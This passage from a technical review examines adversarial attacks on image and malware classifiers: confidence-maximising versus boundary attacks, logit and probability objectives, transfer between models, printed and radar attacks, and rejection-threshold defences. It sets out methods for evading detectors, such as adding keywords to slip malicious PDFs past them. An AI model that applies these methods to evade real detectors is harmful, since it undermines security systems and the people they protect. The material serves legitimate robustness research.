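An ordinary image file stores pixel values as whole numbers, so it can't record a change of a third of a level. Saving the altered image in this form would probably undo many of these attacks, because they end so close to the boundary.

### Attacks that maximize confidence

Security researchers had objected to boundary attacks before DeepFool existed. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first published in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) point out that a malicious file can evade a detector by barely crossing its threshold, but that such attacks are "easily thwarted by slightly adjusting the decision threshold". If every attacked file sits 0.1 past the threshold, the defender can move the threshold by 0.2 and catch them all, though this causes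 a few more false alarms. A better attack lowers the detector's score as far as the budget allows.

Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, later made this a general criticism of the field. They call it a misconception that adversarial examples should be minimally perturbed. The idea comes from the early work on deep networks, which set out to study how sensitive the networks were and not how secure. An attacker who may change an input by up to d_max has no reason to stop at the boundary, so Biggio and Roli have the attacker solve

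maximize max_{l≠k} f_l(x′) − f_k(x′), subject to d(x, x′) ≤ d_max

where f_k is the score of the true class k, and the other term is the highest score of any wrong class. They recommend smallest-change attacks for studying sensitivity and maximum-confidence attacks for assessing security.

The argument is convincing when the attacker can use the whole budget without extra effort or risk. But Biggio and colleagues say that the distance should reflect the attacker's effort, and if each extra change takes work or raises the risk of discovery, a real attacker may prefer to stop somewhere between the decision boundary and the budget limit.

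This argument is also about which attack to run, not how to score it. In both papers, the attack maximizes confidence, but the reported result is how often the classifier is wrong. Biggio and colleagues attacked malicious-PDF detectors that count about 100 keywords in each file. The attacker could only add keywords, and the budget was the number added. They set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 0.5% of harmless files, then plotted the share of malicious files it missed as the budget rose from 0 to 50. Adding five to ten keywords got past a linear detector almost every time.

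Biggio and Roli recommend plotting this kind of curve for every classifier, because the ranking can change with the budget. A classifier that is more accurate on clean inputs can lose accuracy faster as the budget grows, so comparing classifiers at a single budget can favour the wrong one.

### Comparing attacks with different objectives

Alkhouri, Velasquez and Atia (*BOSS*, 2021) put both kinds of attack in one table. Their attack trains a small image generator to produce a picture that resembles the original and makes the classifier output a chosen set of probabilities. For a targeted attack, they ask for a probability of 1 on the target. They compared it on CIFAR-10 with Carlini and Wagner's attack, which lets the user set a minimum logit margin, and with EAD, which is also designed to keep the change small.

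| Attack | Success rate | Average confidence | Average L₂ change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner L₂, margin 0 | 99.55% | 0.437 | 0.42 |
| Carlini–Wagner L₂, margin 10 | 95.24% | 0.996 | 0.78 |
| EAD, elastic-net version | 100% | 0.395 | 0.44 |
| EAD, L₁ version | 100% | 0.375 | 0.56 |
| BOSS, squared-error version | 100% | 0.988 | 1.16 |

The top two rows are the same attack with one setting changed. Changing it more than doubles the confidence, lowers the success rate by four points and nearly doubles the change to the image. EAD and BOSS both succeed every time, but BOSS has two and a half times the confidence and changes the image more than twice as much. The confidence column mostly reflects each attack's objective. It would be a better measure of strength if every attack had maximized confidence under the same limit on L₂ change.

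Alkhouri and colleagues could also request other levels of confidence. In a test on handwritten digits, they kept the correct label but requested a probability of 0.6 for it. The average probability fell from 99.1% to 66.7%, while the classifier's accuracy stayed at 98.1%. An attacker with this much control can largely choose the confidence that a researcher later measures.

### Probability as a search objective

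Probability can still be a useful thing for an attack to maximize. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, propose the Probability Margin Attack, which maximizes

p_max − p_y

where p_y is the probability of the true class and p_max is the highest probability of any wrong class. Many earlier attacks used the logit margin instead, which equals log p_max − log p_y. The two margins always have the same sign, so they agree on whether an attack has succeeded, but they lead the search in different directions. The gradient of the logit margin gives equal weight to raising log p_max and lowering log p_y. The gradient of the probability margin multiplies the first part by p_max and the second by p_y:

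∇(p_max − p_y) = p_max ∇log p_max − p_y ∇log p_y

If the true class has probability 0.6 and the leading wrong class has 0.1, the search puts six times as much weight on lowering the true class as on the leading wrong class. As the two probabilities converge, the weights even out, with more going to the leading wrong class than before.

The attack takes 100 steps. For the first 25 it works on only one of the two probabilities, then switches to the full margin. Its step size depends on the budget, as in the view-invariant study, but starts at twice the budget and shrinks almost to zero by the end of each stage. The attack keeps the perturbation with the highest loss so far rather than the last one. Shrinking the steps and keeping the best perturbation both guard against the overshooting that may have weakened the view-invariant attack at large budgets.

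Xie and colleagues tested it on 29 of the most robust models in RobustBench, with budgets of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 on ImageNet. They scored attacks by robust accuracy, the share of images that the model still labels correctly, so lower means a stronger attack. In ordinary projected gradient descent, replacing the best existing loss with the probability margin lowered robust accuracy on every model, by 0.03 to 1.56 points. On one ImageNet model, a Swin Transformer, the results were:

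| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Gradient descent, cross-entropy | 59.47% |
| Gradient descent, logit margin | 59.31% |
| Gradient descent, probability margin | 57.97% |
| Full Probability Margin Attack | 57.35% |
| AutoAttack | 57.26% |

The full attack came close to AutoAttack in about 3% of the running time. Combined with one other attack, it beat AutoAttack on all 29 models in a quarter of the time, but by no more than 0.15 points.

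Giving more weight to the wrong class's confidence did not strengthen the attack. The researchers multiplied p_max by different constants in the gradient-descent version and tested six models. Raising the constant from 1 to 1.5 made the attack slightly weaker on all six, by 0.07 to 0.44 points.

Probability works well within the search because every candidate is a change to the same image on the same model. The logit scale and number of classes are therefore fixed, and a higher margin means progress. Averages compared across models or attacks lack that common basis. The average also rises when an attack gains probability on images where it has already succeeded. Raising a successful image from 0.70 to 0.99 adds 0.29 to the total probability and nothing to the success count, while turning a failure at 0.45 into a success at 0.55 adds only 0.10 to the total.

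Probability is not always a good objective either. In the PDF experiments, neural networks seemed much harder to fool than the other detectors, and Biggio and colleagues traced this to the search. A network's output g came from a sigmoid function, whose gradient contains the factor g(1 − g). This factor is 0.25 for a file with a score of 0.5, but only 0.0001 for one with a score of 0.9999. The score hardly moved, so the search stopped after a few steps. When they added a term that rewarded resemblance to harmless files, the search had a direction to follow and many more attacks succeeded. The Probability Margin Attack could have a similar problem on very confident models. Its tests may not have revealed this, because all 29 models were adversarially trained, and such models usually have small logits.

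### The same budget on different images

A success rate at a fixed budget also depends on the images. Xie and colleagues collected a million web pictures and attacked the five leading ImageNet models in RobustBench. The pictures had no labels, so the researchers counted an attack as successful if it changed the model's original prediction. Under attack, the models kept their prediction on more than 59% of the standard ImageNet test images but on less than 19% of the web pictures, and their ranking differed between the two sets.

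Many of the web pictures probably show things outside ImageNet's thousand classes, so the models may have had only a slight preference for one label before the attack. Changing such a prediction is less of an achievement than overturning a correct one. The choice of attack also mattered. With the same number of steps, the Probability Margin Attack changed 3.56 to 11.86 percentage points more of the predictions on the web pictures than gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss did.

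## Does a more confident error carry over to other models and to the physical world?

Attackers often can't run an attack directly on the system they want to fool. They may build an adversarial example on their own model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also fools the other model, or they may print it and put it in front of a camera. Many researchers expect confident errors to survive these changes better than low-confidence ones, because an example deep inside the target class's region can shift somewhat toward the boundary and still get the wrong label. If they are right, average target-class probability could provide information about an attack's practical effect that the success rate on the first model can't.

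Some simple arithmetic shows what this depends on. Suppose the true class starts g logits ahead of the target class, and the attack shifts the gap by g + κ, so the target finishes κ ahead. On a second model, or in a photograph, only a share r of that shift remains. If the starting gap is the same there, the target still wins when r(g + κ) is greater than g, which requires

κ > g(1/r − 1)

With a starting gap of 10 logits, the attack needs these margins:

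| Share of the shift that remains, r | Margin needed on the first model, κ |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 30 |
| 0.1 | 90 |

A larger margin helps at every value of r. But an attack with r = 0.8 carries over with a margin of only 3, while one with r = 0.1 fails even with a margin of 80. Confidence on the first model reflects κ but gives no information about r.

### Transfer rises with the logit margin

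The letter κ (kappa) comes from Carlini and Wagner, who built a confidence setting into their attack. The attack searches for an altered image x′ that minimizes the size of the change plus a constant times

f(x′) = max(max_{i≠t} zᵢ − zₜ, −κ)

where zᵢ is the logit of class i on the altered image and t is the target class. Suppose the target's logit is 12 and the next highest is 5. With κ = 0, f is already at its minimum of 0, so the attack gains nothing from its lead of 7 and shrinks the change until the two logits nearly tie. With κ = 20, f is −7 and can still fall to −20, so the attack keeps pushing until the target leads by 20.

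Carlini and Wagner tested whether adversarial examples with a larger margin transfer better. They trained two MNIST networks, each on half of the training images, then attacked one with κ set between 0 and 40 and tested the resulting examples on the other. The success rate on the second network rose linearly with κ and levelled off near 100% at about κ = 20.

The table below converts κ into target-class probability for ten classes. The low end of each range assumes the other nine classes tie for second place, and the high end assumes only one of them has a non-negligible probability. The last column treats the rise in transfer as exactly linear.

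| κ | Target-class probability on the first network | Share of the rise in transfer completed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10–0.50 | 0% |
| 5 | 0.943–0.993 | 25% |
| 10 | 0.9996–0.99995 | 50% |
| 20 | above 0.99999998 | 100% |

Three-quarters of the rise comes after the probability passes 0.94, and half comes after it passes 0.999. The experiment therefore supports the hypothesis if we measure depth in logits. Average target-class probability would have shown very little of the improvement.

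A larger margin also requires a larger change to the image. In Alkhouri and colleagues' comparison of attacks, raising the margin from 0 to 10 nearly doubled the L₂ change. Carlini and Wagner's attack has no upper limit on the change, so their experiment doesn't show whether extra confidence would help an attacker who has already made the largest change allowed.

They repeated the experiment with a second network trained by defensive distillation, in which one network learns to reproduce another's probabilities. Both networks train at a high softmax temperature (100 here), and the finished network runs at a temperature of 1. Examples from the ordinary network also transferred to the distilled one, but the success rate reached 100% only at κ = 40.

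Logit scale alone doesn't explain the higher figure. Here κ refers to the ordinary network's logits, and rescaling the distilled network's logits wouldn't change its labels. Distillation made the logits much larger, with a mean L₁ norm (the sum of their absolute values) of 482, compared with 5.8 for the ordinary network. That scale would matter if the attacker built the examples on the distilled network, because a margin of 20 is tiny on logits of that size.

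Carlini and Wagner recommend testing every defence with both a strong direct attack and high-confidence transferred examples. Transferred examples alone can make a defence look better than it is. Carlini later criticized the DEEPSEC platform for testing each defence with attacks crafted against undefended models.

### Why some attacks transfer better than others

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derive an approximation for how much of an attack's effect reaches a second model. They measure transfer by the second model's loss on the altered input, which is a continuous measure and not a count of successes. For an attack that changes the input by an L₂ distance of ε along the first model's gradient,

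increase in the second model's loss ≈ ε · R · S

S is the size of the second model's gradient, or how steeply its loss rises in the steepest direction. R is the cosine of the angle between the two models' gradients, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. An attack built directly on the second model has R = 1, so its effect is ε · S, the most that any change of size ε can achieve under this approximation.

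The formula does not include the first model's confidence. That model's loss rises by about ε times the size of its gradient, but the attack uses only the gradient's direction. In an invented example, an attacker with ε = 2 wants to fool a model with S = 5 and chooses between two surrogates, which are models that stand in for it.

| | Surrogate A | Surrogate B |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the surrogate's own gradient | 10 | 4 |
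| Cosine with the second model's gradient, R | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Rise in the surrogate's own loss | 20 | 8 |
| Rise in the second model's loss | 3 | 6 |

The attack on surrogate A produces a far more confident error on the surrogate and has half the effect on the second model.

Demontis and colleagues found a similar pattern in real models. They tested support vector machines, logistic regression, neural networks and other classifiers on handwritten digits, Android malware and faces. In the digit experiments, they trained a simpler and a more complex version of each classifier, mostly by changing how strongly training penalized large weights. The attacker's surrogate and the model under attack were trained on separate sets of 5,900 digits, and the attacker never queried the model under attack.

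Within each type of classifier, the simpler version had smaller gradients and was harder to fool directly. Simpler models also typically made better surrogates. Demontis and colleagues explain this by how much a model's loss at a given input varies when they retrain the model on a different sample of the same data:

V = E[ℓ²] − (E[ℓ])²

where ℓ is the loss and E is the average over training samples. If V is large, the attack may exploit a quirk of one particular surrogate. Even a model of the same type, trained on other data, might not share it. So the surrogates that are hardest to push into a confident error tend to produce the errors that transfer best, and ranking attacks by their confidence on different surrogates could put them in the wrong order.

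For attacks on a single surrogate, more confidence should usually help, because a larger step in the same direction moves the outputs of both the surrogate and the target further. Carlini and Wagner tested this case. Demontis and colleagues use only attacks that maximize confidence within a budget, so their experiments don't compare these with attacks that stop at the boundary. They call the better transfer of confidence-maximizing attacks "widely acknowledged" and cite earlier work for it.

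The approximation may also explain why the distilled network needed twice the κ. When Carlini and Wagner attacked MNIST networks directly with random targets, the distilled network required a mean L₂ change of 2.2, 25% more than the ordinary network's 1.76. Suppose the gradients of an ordinary and a distilled network have a cosine of 0.75, as do those of two ordinary networks. An attack with margin κ travels 1 + κ/g times as far as one that stops at the boundary, and 75% of that distance counts towards reaching the second network's boundary. The attack then needs a κ of one-third of g to reach an ordinary network's boundary, and two-thirds of g, or twice as much, to reach one 25% farther away. The 0.75 is invented, but the calculation shows that a small gain in robustness could double the κ needed.

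An attack's success on a second model can depend more on that model's weaknesses than on anything about the first. Lemeire and colleagues optimized the positions of simulated radar reflectors to fool AConvNet, a network that recognizes vehicles in radar images. The reflectors fooled AConvNet on 69.1% of the images it had originally labelled correctly. When the researchers tested the altered images on AlexNet, a general image classifier, the rate was 76.9%. MobileNetV2 was the hardest network to fool with transferred attacks, whichever model they had optimized the attack against.

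### Confidence stops rising before transfer does

In *How the Softmax Output is Misleading*, Ozbulak, De Neve and Van Messem (2018) argue that softmax confidence is a poor measure of an adversarial example's strength. Researchers usually called an example strong if the model used to create it gave it high confidence. Ozbulak and colleagues instead judged strength by whether the example transferred to other models, and found two ways confidence could hide that strength.

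Confidence saturates at 1, even when the logit behind it keeps rising. In one experiment, a photograph of an arctic fox was altered until ResNet-50 labelled it "radio". Three versions of the image had top logits of about 100, 500 and 4,000, and the confidence was 1 for each. The highest logit for any real image in ImageNet's validation set was about 52, and the highest for "radio" was about 23, so a system that checked raw logits could easily flag all three versions.

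Confidence reads as exactly 1 because computers store numbers with limited precision. In the common 32-bit format, the largest number below 1 is about 0.99999994, and anything closer to 1 than to that number rounds up to 1. This happens at a logit margin of about 17 with two classes, or about 24 with a thousand classes if all the non-target logits tie. Beyond that point, the attack can keep raising the target's logit without changing the softmax value.

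Reporting the average to more decimal places wouldn't make it much more useful. With a thousand classes and a margin of 20, the target-class probability is already at least 0.999997, so raising the margin to 4,000 can add at most about two millionths. A higher temperature would separate the three radio images. If all the other logits were 0, a temperature of 100 would give "radio" probabilities of about 0.003, 0.13 and 1. But it would also give every class a probability close to 0.001 on real images, because their logits are so much smaller.

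Ozbulak and colleagues also kept confidence low on purpose. At each step, their second attack raised the logits of two wrong classes, pushing harder on whichever was lower. Both logits rose well above those of the other 998 classes but stayed close to each other. If the other logits are 0, the leading class has a probability of 0.60 whether the top two logits are 20 and 19.6 or 60 and 59.6. When they built such examples on VGG-16 and tested them on ResNet-50, mean confidence stayed near 0.6 while the share that transferred kept rising.

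The logit margin would not have shown this either, since it is 0.4 in both cases. The lead over the true class grows from about 20 to about 60, so the attack has become much stronger for an attacker who only wants to avoid the true label. For an attacker who needs one particular label, a confidence of 0.6 correctly indicates a risk, because a second model could easily output the other wrong class. The paper doesn't specify whether an example had to keep the same wrong label to count as transferred.

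Ozbulak and colleagues trace the two-class idea to Carlini and Wagner, but κ rewards a gap between the target and the next highest class. Nothing in the objective raises the score of a second wrong class.

### How much the softmax study establishes

Ozbulak and colleagues took 2,500 ImageNet validation images that AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50 all labelled correctly, and attacked every image on each network for more than 500 steps. After each step, they recorded the highest logit, its softmax value and whether the altered image fooled the other two networks. They then plotted the average logit and softmax value at each step against the share of examples that had transferred by then.

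In the single-target attack, mean confidence on the first network jumped to 100% almost immediately, when few examples had transferred. It stayed there while the share that transferred rose to 100%. A mean confidence of 100% was therefore compatible with almost any transfer rate. The results were similar for all pairs of networks.

The transfer rate reaches 100% partly because the researchers removed every example that hadn't transferred after 500 steps, reasoning that the optimization sometimes gets stuck. They removed 200 to 500 examples for each pair of networks, so the true rate at 500 steps was between 80% and 92%. The removal doesn't undermine the finding about saturation, because the remaining examples also reached full confidence long before most of them transferred.

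A more serious limit is that the researchers restricted the size of the change only by keeping pixel values valid. As the attack ran, the logits and the rate of transfer rose together, and the images probably became more altered too. The higher logits might predict transfer, or they might simply reflect how much the image has changed. Ozbulak and colleagues write that adding a penalty on distance wouldn't alter their results for logits and softmax, but they don't report testing this. An attack with a budget of 4/255 might never produce a logit near 4,000.

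To separate these explanations, a researcher could build many examples on one network with the same size of change, then check whether those with larger logit margins transfer more often. Raw logits don't fully explain transfer either, since the examples in the two-class experiments also transferred despite a much lower average top logit. Ozbulak and colleagues conclude that a better measure would have to reflect both how large the logits are and how they are spread across classes.

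### Objectives that keep working after confidence saturates

Saturation can stop an attack as well as hide its progress. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss L for the target class is

∇L = −(1 − pₜ)(∇zₜ − ∇z̄)

where ∇z̄ is the average gradient of the other classes' logits, weighted by their probabilities. The factor 1 − pₜ is 0.1 when the target has a probability of 0.9, and about 0.00005 when it leads a single rival by 10 logits. An attack whose steps are proportional to the gradient slows to a crawl. An attack that uses only the gradient's sign continues at full speed until the factor rounds to zero, and then it stops too.

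The gradient of the logit margin has no such factor, so an attack that maximizes the margin can continue as long as changes to the input still change the network's logits. Ozbulak and colleagues used logit gradients because these were faster to compute, and this probably also helped them reach logits in the thousands.

Carlini and Wagner compared seven objectives for their attack. The table shows four of them on MNIST, with random targets.

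| What the attack tries to improve | Success rate | Mean L₂ change on successes |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy loss for the target | 100% | 4.35 |
| Target's probability, up to 0.5 | 55% | 4.03 |
| Target's probability minus the highest other probability | 44% | 3.22 |
| Target's logit minus the highest other logit | 100% | 3.47 |

Cross-entropy always succeeded but needed about 25% more change than the logit margin. The probability margin had the smallest mean change, but that mean covers only the 44% of attempts that succeeded, which were probably the easier ones.

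The probability margin did much better in Xie and colleagues' tests, but they attacked adversarially trained models, whose logits are usually small, and used a fixed perturbation budget. Carlini and Wagner attacked normally trained networks, and their attack had to balance its objective against the size of the perturbation. They measured the gradient of one softmax-based objective at about 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial example. These differ by a factor of about half a million, so no single weighting of objective against size works throughout the search.

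Logits change much more evenly. Carlini and Wagner moved in a straight line from each of 1,000 test images to its adversarial version and found that the target's logit rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. This makes the linear arithmetic at the start of this section reasonable for the attacked network, but it doesn't show that a second network responds the same way.

Saturation had also made defensive distillation look effective. Its designers reported that it cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner traced several of these attacks' failures to the distilled network's huge logits, which made the softmax gradients round to zero. Their own attack, using the logit objective, succeeded on every image. They also trained networks at temperatures from 1 to 100 and found almost no correlation (−0.05) between temperature and the size of the change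 the attack needed.

These comparisons measure how well each objective works on the network under attack, so they don't show which one transfers best. A logit objective does let the attacker reach margins such as κ = 20, where Carlini and Wagner found nearly complete transfer.

### Saving, printing and photographing

Saving an altered image can undo an attack even on the same model, because ordinary image files round pixel values to whole numbers. If every change is smaller than 0.5, rounding restores the original image and the attack disappears. Larger changes mostly survive. Carlini and Wagner note that rounding rarely affects the fast gradient sign method when it changes pixels by 10% of their range.

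The rounding errors left over from larger changes do little harm because they are unrelated to the attack. Suppose each of the 268,203 pixel values that the ImageNet classifier Inception v3 takes as input has the same influence on the logit margin. An attack that shifts every value by one level in the right direction then moves the margin about 1,800 times as far as typical rounding errors do, because its changes all add up while the errors partly cancel. Even a small margin would therefore protect against disturbances of this kind.

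An attack can also survive rounding without extra confidence. Carlini and Wagner set κ to 0 in their main experiments, so their examples ended close to the boundary. When rounding an image spoiled the attack, they adjusted one pixel value at a time until it worked again, and this never failed. On ImageNet, they could produce any label they wanted by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel value, which shifts it by one level.

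Printing and photographing an image disturbs it much more. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) built adversarial examples on Inception v3, printed them and photographed the prints with a mobile phone. Inception v3 still misclassified a significant fraction of the photographs. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* reports that a printed example also fooled a phone app that used a different model. The review adds that the prints seemed to work only when they were directly in front of the camera, with little variation in distance, angle or lighting.

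*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) used a set-up similar to the earlier study's but had less success with ordinary digital attacks. It tested one-step and iterative gradient attacks with budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 levels out of 255, using 113 handheld photographs from an iPhone 13 Pro. Printing destroyed the perturbations, and the classifier labelled the photographs correctly. The results may differ because of the printers, cameras or attack settings.

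The researchers then added a straight-through estimator to the same attacks. This technique calculates the loss from the classifier's predictions on the physical version of the image, then applies the resulting gradient to the digital image as if printing had changed nothing. The new examples worked in the physical world and in many cases reduced the classifier's accuracy to zero, but they did poorly when the classifier received the digital files directly.

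The digital and physical tests therefore ranked the two kinds of attack in opposite orders. An attacker who chose between them by digital success rate would have picked the one that stops working when printed. Choosing by digital confidence would probably have led to the same mistake, since the print-aware attacks weren't designed to raise it. In the earlier arithmetic, the straight-through estimator raised r, while an attack that maximizes digital confidence raises only κ.

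A change of viewpoint can have a similar effect. At a budget of 3, Green and colleagues' two attacks produced equal target-class confidence on the images used to build the perturbations. On unseen images, the view-invariant attack produced more than three times as much confidence as the iterative one.

In Lemeire and colleagues' radar study, the attack's success depended on the range of views used to build it. For one class of vehicle, four reflectors fooled the network on 72.9% of the training views and 71.0% of the others. When the researchers spaced the training views 90° apart instead of 10°, the gap between training and unseen views widened, and the average success rate over all classes fell to 37.0%. Reflectors with random positions and tilts, still facing four directions, fooled the network only 7.4% of the time. All these results come from simulations, and the researchers know of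 no published attack of this kind that has been validated with a real radar flight.

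## When does the classifier's confidence decide whether an attack works?

Many systems act on a classifier's label only if its confidence is high enough. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a home assistant that interprets a command as a request to text a sensitive message to someone. If its confidence in the recipient's name is low, it can ask before sending. When confidence falls below a set level, called the rejection threshold, a system might ask the user, pass the case to a human reviewer or do nothing. To make such a system act on the wrong label, an attack has to produce that label with enough confidence to pass the threshold.

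*ATRO* (2020), a study of adversarial training with a rejection option, traces the idea to work by Chow in 1957. A wrong label carries a penalty of 1 and a rejection a penalty of c. If confidence were accurate, accepting a label at confidence p would carry an expected penalty of 1 − p, so the system should accept when p is at least 1 − c. If c is 0.1, the threshold is 0.9. With two classes, the top label always has a confidence of at least 0.5, so rejecting gains nothing once c reaches 0.5. This reasoning depends on the confidence being calibrated, and an attacker can break that calibration.

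### Success at a threshold

For a rejection threshold τ, success at the threshold is the share of attempts in which the target class ranks first and has a probability of at least τ:

S(τ) = (1/n) Σ sᵢ · [pᵢ ≥ τ]

The bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. At τ = 0 this is the ordinary success rate.

Suppose three attacks target a classifier with ten classes. Attack 1 succeeds on 90% of inputs, with a target-class probability of 0.45 in every success. Attack 2 succeeds on 50%, with a probability of 0.95 in every success. Attack 3 succeeds on 90%, like attack 1, but the probability is 0.95 in a third of its successes and 0.20 in the rest. In every failure, the target's probability is close to 0.

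| | S | C | A | S(0.5) | S(0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack 1 | 90% | 0.45 | 0.405 | 0% | 0% |
| Attack 2 | 50% | 0.95 | 0.475 | 50% | 50% |
| Attack 3 | 90% | 0.45 | 0.405 | 30% | 30% |

With a threshold of 0.5, attack 1 never works and attack 2 works as often as before. Both averages give some indication of this, since attack 2 has a higher A and a much higher C. But attacks 1 and 3 have identical S, C and A, even though, of the two, only attack 3 ever passes the threshold. If the system's designer raised the threshold to 0.97, all three attacks would fail.

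The averages limit the share of successes that reach the threshold to between (C − τ)/(1 − τ) and C/τ. For attack 2 at a threshold of 0.5, the lower limit is 90% of successes, so S(0.5) must be at least 45%. For an attack with the averages of attack 1, S(0.5) could be anything from 0% to about 80%. A reader who knew only S, C and A therefore couldn't tell which attack was the greater threat to this system. They could tell from the full distribution of probabilities, and for thresholds above 0.5 they could read S(τ) from the threshold curve whose area is A.

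Confidence beyond the threshold gains the attacker nothing, though it still raises both averages.

### Training a network to be unsure about attacked inputs

A threshold works better if attacked inputs get low confidence, and Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, trained networks to behave this way. Standard adversarial training teaches a network to give the correct label high confidence everywhere within the training budget ε. Nothing constrains the network beyond that budget, and attackers often find adversarial examples just outside it. Stutz and colleagues instead trained the network to become less certain as the image moves away from the original. For an image whose most-changed pixel has moved by d, the training target for the true class is

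λ + (1 − λ)/K, where λ = (1 − d/ε)¹⁰

and each of the other K − 1 classes gets (1 − λ)/K. With ten classes, a clean image has a target of 100% for the true class. At a tenth of the budget, λ is 0.35 and the true class's target is already down to 41%. At half the budget λ is about 0.001, so every class has a target of roughly 10%. The researchers expected the network to stay uncertain beyond the budget and under other kinds of attack, because "no idea" is a more sensible answer to extrapolate than a confident label.

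Half of each training batch is clean images. For the other half, the training attack searches for the change that gives any wrong class the highest probability, since high-probability errors are the most likely to pass a threshold.

Stutz and colleagues then chose each network's threshold so that it rejected at most 1% of the clean images that the network labelled correctly. For their network on SVHN, the house-number images, this gave a threshold of about 0.6. They measured a thresholded robust error, which is one count divided by another:

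- The numerator is the number of test images that have at least one allowed version, altered or not, that the network accepts and labels wrongly.
- The denominator is the number of test images that have at least one allowed version that the network accepts.

If 950 of 1,000 images have a version the network accepts, and 380 have one it accepts with a wrong label, the error is 380/950 = 40%. This is close to an untargeted S(τ), but it also includes the network's ordinary mistakes and leaves out images the network always rejects. The researchers ran several attacks on each image and counted an error if any worked.

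The table compares the paper's method with adversarial training on the same mix of clean and attacked images. Both were trained only on L∞ attacks with a budget of 0.03, and both could reject inputs.

| Attack and budget | SVHN, standard | SVHN, calibrated | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞, 0.03 | 56.0% | 39.1% | 62.7% | 68.4% |
| L∞, 0.06 | 88.4% | 53.1% | 93.7% | 92.4% |
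| L₂, 2 | 99.4% | 29.0% | 98.4% | 52.2% |
| L₁, 24 | 99.5% | 31.7% | 98.4% | 58.8% |
| L₀, 10 | 73.6% | 3.5% | 74.4% | 23.0% |

The new training helped most against kinds of attack that neither network had trained on. On CIFAR-10, it was slightly worse than standard adversarial training against the attack used in training, but it made fewer mistakes on clean images (10.1% compared with 16.6%). A confidence threshold did not protect normally trained networks. Their thresholded error against the L∞ attack was at least 99.9% on both datasets, so almost every image had an altered version that the network accepted and misclassified.

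The calibrated network's measured error depended heavily on how thoroughly the researchers searched for attacks. On SVHN, the best single attack run against it gave an error of 23.6%, while all the runs together gave 39.1%. For the standard network the figures were 52.1% and 56.0%. Stutz and colleagues took the calibrated network's larger gap as a sign that it was harder to attack. The gap also means that a less thorough evaluation would have understated the calibrated network's error much more than the standard network's.

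### What stronger attacks found

Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, retested the method with attacks they describe as stronger than the originals. They also tested a method by Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart*, which combines confidence with a second score that the network learns. Chen and colleagues' own method ignores confidence and rejects an input if a small further change would alter its label.

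Their robust accuracy is the share of images that the classifier accepts and labels correctly when clean, and either rejects or labels correctly under every attack they tried. These are the CIFAR-10 results:

| Defence | Clean images rejected | Robust accuracy, 8/255 | Robust accuracy, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, no rejection | 0% | 47.6% | 10.8% |
| Adversarial training, confidence threshold | 13.0% | 50.0% | 10.5% |
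| Confidence-calibrated training | 9.1% | 27.7% | 8.8% |
| Confidence and a learned score | 12.1% | 48.8% | 11.3% |
| Adversarial training, label-change check | 9.6% | 56.7% | 17.1% |

Adding a confidence threshold to adversarial training raised robust accuracy by only 2.4 points at the smaller budget, and the system rejected 13% of clean images. At the larger budget, robust accuracy fell slightly, which is possible because a rejected clean image counts as an error. The label-change check raised robust accuracy by 9.1 points. It directly tests how close an input is to the decision boundary, so it doesn't depend on the scale of the logits.

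In Chen and colleagues' retest, the calibrated network lost its advantage against larger L∞ changes on SVHN. Stutz and colleagues had reported an error of 53.1% at a budget of 0.06, but Chen and colleagues' figures imply 94.5% at 16/255, which is about 0.063. The two measures differ mainly because the second counts rejected clean images as errors. The network rejected less than 8% of clean images, so most of the gap probably comes from the attacks, as Chen and colleagues suggest. The advantage remained on MNIST. At a budget of 0.4, beyond the 0.3 used in training, the calibrated network had a robust accuracy of 75.5%, while adversarial training with a confidence threshold had 0%. The retest covered only L∞ attacks, so it didn't test the large gains against L₂, L₁ and L₀ attacks.

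Rejections can cause problems too. Chen and colleagues describe a self-driving system that rejects a slightly altered speed-limit sign and then can't determine how to react, so a person has to step in. An attacker who only wants to disrupt the system can aim for low confidence instead of high. On MNIST, the calibrated network rejected 1.82% of clean images, but an attacker could make it reject 99.3% of the test images by changing pixels by no more than 0.02, about five brightness levels out of 255. Its training makes this likely, since the target confidence falls steeply near each clean image. S(τ) counts all these rejections as failed attacks.

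Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves a limit on how much any rejection rule can help. Suppose a system accepts and correctly labels a clean image, and either rejects or correctly labels every version within a distance ε. From it you can build a classifier that never rejects and that labels every version within ε/2 correctly:

1. Show the altered image to the system. If the system accepts it, use that label.
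2. If not, search within ε/2 of the altered image for an image that the system accepts, and use its label.

The search can always succeed, because the clean image is within ε/2. Any image it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the clean image, so the system must have labelled it correctly. The search in step 2 would usually take far too much computation to be practical, but the argument is a good check on published claims. If a system has 90% robust accuracy with rejection on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, then a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255 must exist. The best known classifier trained without extra data had about 79%. Tramèr applied the check to 14 published detection defences, and the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any known. Other researchers had already broken many of the 14.

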